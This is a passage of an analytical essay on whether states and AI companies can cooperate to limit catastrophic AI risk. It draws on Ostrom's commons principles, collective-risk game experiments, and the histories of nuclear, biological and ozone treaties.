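Ostrom first looked for specific rules that worked everywhere and found none. The lasting institutions shared more general features, which she set out as eight design principles. The table compares these principles with the situation in frontier AI.

| Principle | What it requires | How well frontier AI fits |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the group shares and who belongs to it | Partly: there are few leading companies, but newcomers can catch up and models can be copied |
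| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits on use fit the resource and match what members contribute | Poorly: the same limit can cost a leader and a follower very different amounts |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Poorly: the companies could all meet in one room, but the public is not there |
| Monitoring | Monitors belong to the group or answer to it | Poorly: training is secret, and evaluators need a company's permission to enter |
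| Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | Partly: they suit small breaches but come too late for an irreversible one |
| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Partly: companies can use national courts, but rival states have no court they both trust |
| The right to organise | Governments let the group make its own rules | Partly: some agreements between companies need government support to be legal |
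| Nested layers | Small institutions work within larger ones | Partly: companies and states can make rules, but the international layer is weak |

Garrido-Merchán applies the principles to resources a community can pool, such as training data, computing power and openly shared models. Preventing a catastrophe is a different problem, since one person's safety does not reduce another's. The closest equivalent to the pasture is the world's remaining margin of safety, which any company can reduce by taking risks.

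In Törbel, the people who made the rules would themselves suffer if the pasture failed. AI companies would suffer from a catastrophe too, but so would billions of people who have no say in what the companies agree to. Törbel could also recover from mistakes. If a villager sent one cow too many, the official imposed a fine and the grass grew back. If a single breach by an AI company could cause irreversible harm, the group would have to punish much smaller offences, such as hiding a worrying test result. That requires close monitoring, one of the principles that frontier AI fits worst.

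The last principle describes polycentric governance, in which several authorities overlap. It works well when partial efforts add up, as with carbon emissions, where a city that cuts its own helps a little even if its neighbours do nothing. It works less well when one outsider can cause the disaster that everyone else has worked to prevent. In their review of collective action on AI, de Neufville and Baum considered government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities, and concluded that no single approach would solve every problem.

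### Paying to avert a shared loss

It is hard to tell which of Törbel's rules mattered, because there is no otherwise identical village with different rules to compare it with. Experimenters can change one rule at a time. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which students played in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

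Of the ten groups at each level of risk, five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

Not all of these groups made a mistake. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. At 10%, the players were better off missing the target, and at 50% they gained nothing on average by reaching it. Only the groups at 90% had a clear reason to pay, and half of them still failed.

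People who think the risk from AI is small may therefore refuse to pay for safety, even if they are good at cooperating. The size of the loss also matters. Players in the experiment couldn't lose more than the money they had left, whereas the losses from an AI catastrophe could far exceed what a company saves by hurrying. Paying for safety would then be justified at a much lower probability of catastrophe.

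The result at 90% has held up. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues ran the same game with 15 new groups of six people, and 60% of them reached the target on their first attempt. Only a third of the 15 groups of 18 people did. Olson would have expected larger groups to do worse, but with so few groups the difference could be due to chance.

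The 2016 experiment also included a version closer to international negotiations. In each group, eighteen players formed six "countries" of three, and each country's representative decided how much of its money to contribute. Only a third of the groups reached the target in the first game. Voters could then replace their representatives. Those they re-elected had contributed less than those they dismissed, although this pattern was weaker after the second game. By the third game, the more generous representatives made up for the selfish ones' shortfall in 10 of the 15 groups, up from 4 in the first. Voters who want to avert a disaster may still choose a leader who gets other countries to pay for it.

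### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these games, the players knew exactly how much the group had to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when they don't. Four hundred students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a certain threshold, everyone lost a further sum.

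Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but they could break their pledges. Some groups knew only the range in which the threshold or the loss would fall, and a spinning wheel determined the exact value afterwards.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
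|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets but contributed about half as much. A known threshold gives players a stronger reason to contribute, because one player's chips can decide the outcome. Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players contribute 135. The last player can then prevent a €15 loss by contributing 15 chips, which cost €6.

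If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who pays for the chip, and the chip also earns that player €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20, though it is worth €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty about the threshold thus turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not paying even though everyone would gain if everyone paid.

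The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the range of possible thresholds is R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than €1 only if R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges above and below that value. With a range of 10 chips, four of ten groups contributed enough to be certain of avoiding the loss. With ranges of 20 and 30, no group avoided the loss. Players also kept their pledges less often as the range widened. When they knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, compared with 80% at a range of 10, 55% at 20 and 18% at 100.

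Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before it is catastrophically dangerous, so AI is probably far on the wrong side of this line. People also disagree widely about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was large enough to make contributing worthwhile. That result may not apply to AI, because many people in the debate doubt that there will be a catastrophe at all.

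Governments could agree on an artificial threshold, such as a limit on the computing power companies may use to train a model. Crossing it wouldn't automatically cause a disaster, so somebody would have to punish violators. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise recommend enforcement, such as trade restrictions, when fear of crossing a threshold isn't enough.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar but milder effect in a ten-round game with groups of six. When the players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups contributed that much. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% did, but average contributions fell only from $119 to $101. One likely reason is that every dollar reduced the risk in this game, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had to contribute 100 chips before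 they reduced it at all. Cooperation may therefore suffer less if each safety measure visibly lowers the danger.

Hurlstone and colleagues also tested early warnings. Halfway through the game, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The share of groups contributing at least $120 was 30% without an early warning, 40% with the wider range and 70% with the narrower one. With only ten groups in each condition, the increase from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant. Groups given the narrower range could guarantee their safety by contributing $132, or $22 a person, but only two of the ten did.

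An incident like the Hugging Face break-in is a much vaguer warning. The break-in gave people a reason to worry more about AI agents, but it didn't show how much more capable the agents would have to be to cause a catastrophe. The players in these experiments also knew the odds of each possible threshold, but nobody knows those odds for AI. It is unclear how much this matters. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies found that groups did better when they knew the odds, while others found no significant difference.

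### Votes that bind everyone

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested whether a group could protect a resource by voting. Each generation was five people who shared a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, all later generations got nothing. Each generation had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

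When people chose individually, 68% took 10 units or fewer, which was their fair share. This was not enough to save the pool, because if four people take 10 units each and one takes 20, the group uses 60, which is 10 more than its combined fair share. Of the 18 pools due to pass to a second generation, only four survived the first, and none survived to the fourth.

In another version of the game, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median amount. All 20 pools survived in every generation. The vote allowed a majority to overrule the greediest players. It also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did, and the share of cooperators rose by about 20 percentage points.

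Hauser and colleagues then let two of the five players ignore the vote. They simulated longer games by drawing at random from the players' real decisions. After 15 generations, 84% of the pools survived if everyone had to follow the vote, but only 1.5% did if two players could ignore it. A national AI law resembles the second case if companies in other countries can still race.

These results have replicated well. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments, and Hauser's was one of the 13 whose main finding held up. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) ran the version without voting in a laboratory with groups of three. Only 29% of their sequences reached a second generation, compared with 22% in the original,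 and again none reached the fourth.

*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) combined voting with an uncertain threshold. Some groups knew they could safely take 40 units, while others knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. The table shows how often a group left the pool intact.

| | Known limit | Uncertain limit |
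|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 17% | 23% |
| Binding vote | 88% | 85% |

This is the most hopeful result for a danger like AI, but the design makes it look better than it is. The true limit was always 40, the midpoint of the range, so groups that aimed for the middle always succeeded. If the limit had been equally likely to fall anywhere between 30 and 50, about half of those groups would have destroyed the pool. Voting can stop a minority from taking too much, but the majority can still misjudge how much is safe.

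Voting also worked only because most players were willing to give up money for strangers. Selfish players would have voted to empty the pool, since only later groups would suffer. People who decide about AI have more at stake, because a catastrophe could happen in their own lifetimes. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) found that people generally took better care of a shared resource if they had a 50% chance of receiving it in the next generation. But a personal stake helps only if voters believe in the danger, because a majority that doubts it will vote to go ahead.

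### From students to states and companies

Most of the players in these experiments were students or people recruited online, playing for small sums. They had equal resources, and most conditions had only 10 to 20 groups. Small differences in design can also change the results. Higher risk made Milinski's groups more likely to pay, but people in Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race took as many chances at a 90% risk as at 60%. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how likely states or companies are to succeed.

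Barrett and Dannenberg's theory predicted that self-interested players would contribute nothing when the threshold was very uncertain, but the students gave 77 chips per group. A company that answers to shareholders may be less generous. Uncertain thresholds could therefore hinder cooperation among companies even more than among students, and voting may help companies less because its benefits depend on generosity.

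States and companies also have advantages the students lacked. They can negotiate for years, write detailed contracts, inspect each other and link agreements on AI to other issues. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups exchanged a few numbers before making a single decision, whereas Törbel's villagers built their institutions over generations.

States have no one to enforce the result of a vote among them. In Hauser's experiment, the rules applied the median vote to everyone, and nobody could refuse. Because global problems often have no central authority with that power, Lohse and Waichman tested whether players could enforce cooperation themselves. After each decision, group members could pay to reduce each other's earnings. With this option, the share of sequences that reached a second generation rose from 29% to 56%, but only 3 of 18 reached the fourth.

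## What do past agreements on dangerous technologies show?

States can't bind each other by majority vote, so they rely on treaties, which bind only the states that join. More than 250,000 treaties exist, on subjects from fishing to nuclear weapons, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few.

### How often treaties work

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, carried out the first systematic review of studies that measure treaties' effects statistically. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 such studies, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. The treaties fell into six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims.

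Some treaties may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies have associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design associated with a greater chance of success. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which weakens the case for the many AI proposals that consist mainly of transparency measures. But states may accept penalties only when they already intend to comply. Enforcement would then be more a sign that a treaty was likely to succeed than the cause of its success.

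Trade agreements are easier to enforce than most other agreements. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring claims against each other. A country that raises its tariffs risks losing access to other markets, because each side can later withdraw its own concessions. Disarmament depends more on inspection, because one state's secret breach can endanger everyone.

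The main difficulty with all this research is that countries choose which treaties to join. A useless treaty looks effective if only well-behaved countries join, and a useful one can look harmful if countries join because they have a serious problem. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that this bias is real but argued that a treaty can attract willing states and also constrain them afterwards. The same problem affects one of Hoffman's more surprising results. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, he reports that ratification had much smaller effects than signing, and that entry into force had none. He concludes that treaties work by changing norms during the negotiations. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed after they had already decided to change their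 policies.

The review's coverage is also limited. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the studies covered 53 treaties. The review left out agreements between only two countries, which excludes nearly all American and Soviet arms control. Most statistical studies would also show no effect from a treaty that prevented one nuclear war in a century. The review is a good reason to distrust broad treaties without penalties, but it provides little evidence about a deal between two great powers, so we need to look at individual cases for that.

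| Agreement | Who had to agree | What they would give up | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Mainly the United States and the Soviet Union | American bombs, the Soviet bomb project and control over dangerous nuclear plants | International ownership and inspection | No agreement, then an arms race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Almost every state | The right to build nuclear weapons, for all but five members | International inspectors | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
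| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties (1972–2026) | Two states | Some weapons, and the freedom to build more | Satellites, later also inspections | Large cuts, but no limits since February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Almost every state | All biological weapons | No formal verification | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | The main producers first, then everyone | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and air measurements | About 98% of the chemicals phased out |

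### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials seriously considered giving them up. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, produced the most detailed proposal (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

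Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, made it tougher. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto in atomic matters. Soviet resources would be surveyed first, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain.

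The United States and the Soviet Union could both say they favoured a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about who should make concessions first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal secrets early, and the United States could then withdraw having given up very little. Under Gromyko's, the United States would lose its monopoly before it had much assurance that nobody else was building a bomb. Splitting the process into small, matching steps might have reduced this problem, but by the middle of 1946 neither government was negotiating seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe think that both mostly wanted propaganda, and that there were so many obstacles that removing one would not have saved the plan.

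In December 1946, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more encouraging lesson. A proposal for international ownership of a whole industry, which would normally have seemed absurd, became the basis of official American policy within months. The destruction of two cities had shown everyone the danger, and the war had made people more willing to try radical ideas.

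### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, while the other members promised never to acquire any. In return, those members got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian programmes do not supply material for bombs.

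States accepted these inspections partly because nuclear technology is fairly isolated. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns a lot about a country's ability to make a bomb, but little about its army or the rest of its industry. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so make an attack less likely.

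President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty has therefore been least effective with the countries that most wanted a bomb. American alliances also account for some of the restraint elsewhere, since countries such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection.

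Inspections have improved after failures. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. The IAEA responded by asking states, from 1997, to accept a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity.

Inspectors still need the host country's consent, as Iran has shown. American and Israeli forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA has not inspected them since, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The agency estimates that Iran has 972 pounds (about 440 kg) of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. It also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the United States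 was threatening to attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*. On 12 November, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Xinhua's *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026).

A member can legally leave the NPT with three months' notice. If a state cheats or leaves, the others can take the matter to the Security Council, impose sanctions or attack. In Iran, attacks destroyed some of the nuclear equipment but also left inspectors knowing less about what remains.

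### American and Soviet arms control

The two superpowers needed only each other's agreement to limit their own arsenals, but at first they could not agree on how to check compliance. In 1964 they discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, both countries were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on well-known launch pads, so each side could tell them apart by satellite. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, followed in 1972 without any inspections.

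Technology can also make arms control harder. Three rounds of US-Soviet talks on weapons that destroy satellites failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such arguments, but satellites had become so important to both countries' armed forces that neither side wanted the other to inspect them closely.

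In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping lead to the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, and to the deep cuts of START I in 1991. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. The end of the Cold War explains much of that fall, but the treaties let each side reduce its arsenal while checking that the other did the same.

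The last of these treaties, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

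Since 2020, China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600. The American official Thomas DiNanno argues in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* that a treaty with only one other nuclear power is no longer appropriate. But the United States and Russia still have about 4,000 warheads each, so China has little reason to accept limits before it catches up. The same difficulty could arise in AI. A deal between two leaders becomes less attractive to both as a third party gains on them, and the third party may prefer to wait until it has caught up.

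The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they repeated the 1985 declaration and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set out no steps towards limits. Xi Jinping also left out China's usual condition that Russia and the United States make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may or may not mean that China is slightly more open to negotiations.

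### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969, so it gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union also signed, but then secretly expanded its programme, partly inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to Western intelligence. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

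The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. Some people in the Soviet bioweapons programme assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating only if the other also cooperates, that belief is enough to destroy cooperation even if it is false. The convention gave neither side a good way to disprove it.

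Verifying a ban on biological weapons is hard because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a weapons programme can start from a single vial. Medicine, farming and the food industry also use biotechnology, so inspectors would see many commercial secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would expose such secrets without catching cheats. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks, including "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites at another member's request. But a right to inspect achieves little unless governments are willing to use it, and nobody has ever carried out a challenge inspection.

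Most countries appear to have complied with the ban on biological weapons anyway. These weapons are unpredictable and can infect the attacker's own people, which makes them easier to give up. But cheating by one large state was enough to create the danger the convention was supposed to prevent.

### Why Montreal succeeded

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They joined even though free riding would be expected to be a serious problem, since the ozone layer protects every country, including any that keeps using the chemicals.

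The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty has to be self-enforcing to succeed, because no world government can enforce it. This means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. No country will cut alone. Treaty members do what is best for them as a group, so three members wouldn't cut either, because each would pay 10 and receive 9. Four members would cut, because each would receive 12. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting, and it would lose its net gain of 2. A fifth country won't join, since it would pay 10 for an extra benefit of 3. The stable treaty therefore has only four members, who gain 2 each while the 96 outsiders gain 12 each. If all 100 countries cut,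 each would gain 290.

If each cut instead benefits every country by only 0.12, a group needs 84 members before cutting is worthwhile, so the stable treaty has 84 members. But even if all 100 countries cut, each would gain only 2. In this model, then, a treaty attracts many members only when there is little to gain from cooperation.

Trade restrictions can give countries a reason to join a treaty they would otherwise stay out of. In the first example, an outsider loses a net 7 by joining. Suppose every member stops buying certain goods from outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.2 from each member's boycott, while the members lose nothing. With more than 35 members, an outsider loses more by staying out than by joining, so everyone joins and nobody wants to leave. With fewer than 35, the boycott is too weak to make joining worthwhile. The restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt,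 and the remaining task is to get enough countries to join at the start.

Several features of the Montreal Protocol fit this theory. The protocol restricted trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in some products that contained them. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. The threat to restrict trade was believable because members' own companies would have lost business if production had moved to non-member countries.

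Compliance was also unusually easy to check. When emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists noticed the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities cracked down.

Climate agreements lack most of these advantages. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set targets for rich countries but had no effective penalty for missing them. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Almost every country joined, as Barrett's theory would predict for a treaty that demands little. But the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century.

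The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly for reasons other than its design. CFCs had a limited number of uses and a few large producers, some of which were developing substitutes, while fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. The US government also calculated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to Americans even if no other country did the same, so it didn't face a prisoner's dilemma. If the United States or China reached the same conclusion about limiting dangerous AI, a treaty would be much easier to start.

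### Restraint without a treaty

Sometimes people hold back a technology without any treaty. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) disputed the common view that economic forces make every valuable technology inevitable. She listed technologies that she thought worries about safety or ethics had greatly slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and some medical research. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

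Grace also argued that people exaggerate how strong economic incentives are. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She added that building an AI system has no real economic value if it would probably destroy its makers. People might still build it by mistake, which is more a problem of persuasion than of coordination.

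Of her examples, Asilomar is the closest to pacing in AI. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the experiments turned out safer than people had feared.

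Human cloning has remained off limits for much longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries then banned reproductive cloning of people. The UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, but no case of a cloned human has yet been confirmed. Grace observes that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically altering people, although she thinks these could make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a researcher who edited the genes of babies.

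The usual objection is that the incentives to develop these technologies were much weaker than they are for AI. This is a strong objection to the examples of cloning and Asilomar. A cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up, and cloning offers no evident military advantage. The Asilomar scientists were mostly academics who depended on public money, and a delay of several months meant fewer publications for them rather than billions of dollars in losses. The objection is weaker for nuclear energy and medicine, where cautious rules have cost companies a great deal. But there, governments were restraining companies on their own territory, with little fear that a foreign rival would use the delay to become more powerful. Grace's list is therefore better evidence that countries can regulate AI at home than that rival countries will hold back together.

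Grace's examples also include wartime secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to keep some nuclear research out of journals so that it would not help Germany. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin in 1942 that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing its research could alarm its rivals in the same way.

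### What carries over to AI

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, with their legal obligations and inspections, as the strongest precedents for AI. Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology in one helpful way, since both depend on inputs that few people can make. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and training a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips from a short list of suppliers. States that controlled the chip supply could also pressure others to join an agreement, as members of the Montreal Protocol did, but only until those outside it could make enough good chips themselves.

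But chips are harder to track than nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they are not radioactive, so border detectors can't find them. There is also no equivalent of the air samples that revealed cheating on the Montreal Protocol without anyone entering a factory.

The software is a bigger problem, because someone who copies a finished model can run it with far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it, while someone who steals the design of a bomb still needs the uranium. Britain had similar trouble in the early 19th century, when it banned the export of industrial machinery and people smuggled out the designs. Deleting one copy of a model also removes less of the threat than dismantling a missile does, because other copies may remain. An agreement on AI would therefore have to take effect before companies trained the dangerous systems, or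 protect those systems very well afterwards.

AI also combines the two features that made earlier negotiations fail. The same model may help to defend a computer network or attack it, just as some satellites can repair or destroy others, and no one outside the data centre can see the difference. Like biotechnology, AI is spreading throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector might learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. An agreement limited to the few largest training projects would avoid some of these problems because it would not cover most uses of AI.

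Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments funded and controlled nuclear research in its first decades. Additional nuclear weapons are worth less once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack. There is no obvious point at which a country would have enough AI, so rivals may find it harder to agree on a limit. Most people understood the danger of atomic bombs after Hiroshima, while the case for some AI risks still depends on theoretical arguments.

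Where verification is too difficult, some researchers look to the less formal methods of nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions shared norms, openness about military activities and contact between experts. Hoffman's finding that transparency did not make treaties more effective gives reason to doubt these methods, but his review did not cover the two-country agreements in which the superpowers used them most.

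Rapid technological change would strain any of these arrangements, but two older treaties offer partial solutions. The Biological Weapons Convention never mentions synthetic biology. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that lawyers generally apply it to new techniques anyway, because international law does not usually depend on the technology involved. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could similarly ban certain dangerous capabilities, whatever method produced them, and let a technical body revise the details.

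Neither solution helps much if the first agreement comes too late. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned their government that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years after the first American test, and the NPT followed nineteen years after that.

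## Do democracies decide well about uncertain and long-term dangers?

Bush and Conant gave their warning in secret, and most Americans learned about the atomic bomb only after it had destroyed Hiroshima. Voters in democracies already know about AI, and they elect the governments that would regulate it at home and sign any international agreement. Whether countries can manage AI jointly therefore depends partly on how well voters judge an unfamiliar danger, and on whether elected politicians will pay to prevent it and keep the promises of earlier governments.

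### Can a crowd be wiser than its members?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. The group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters make their mistakes independently.

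If 101 people vote independently between two options and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The votes are like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, and with more tosses it becomes less likely that most come out wrong. But if each voter does slightly worse than chance and is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

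Real voters rely on much of the same evidence, so their mistakes aren't independent, even if they vote in secret and never talk to each other. Suppose the evidence points to the right answer three times in four. Each voter is right 70% of the time when it does and 30% of the time when it doesn't, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority of 101 voters is now right only about 75% of the time. A majority of 100 million would do no better, because bad evidence misleads most of them at once. With AI, much of the evidence comes from a few companies, which also decide what to redact.

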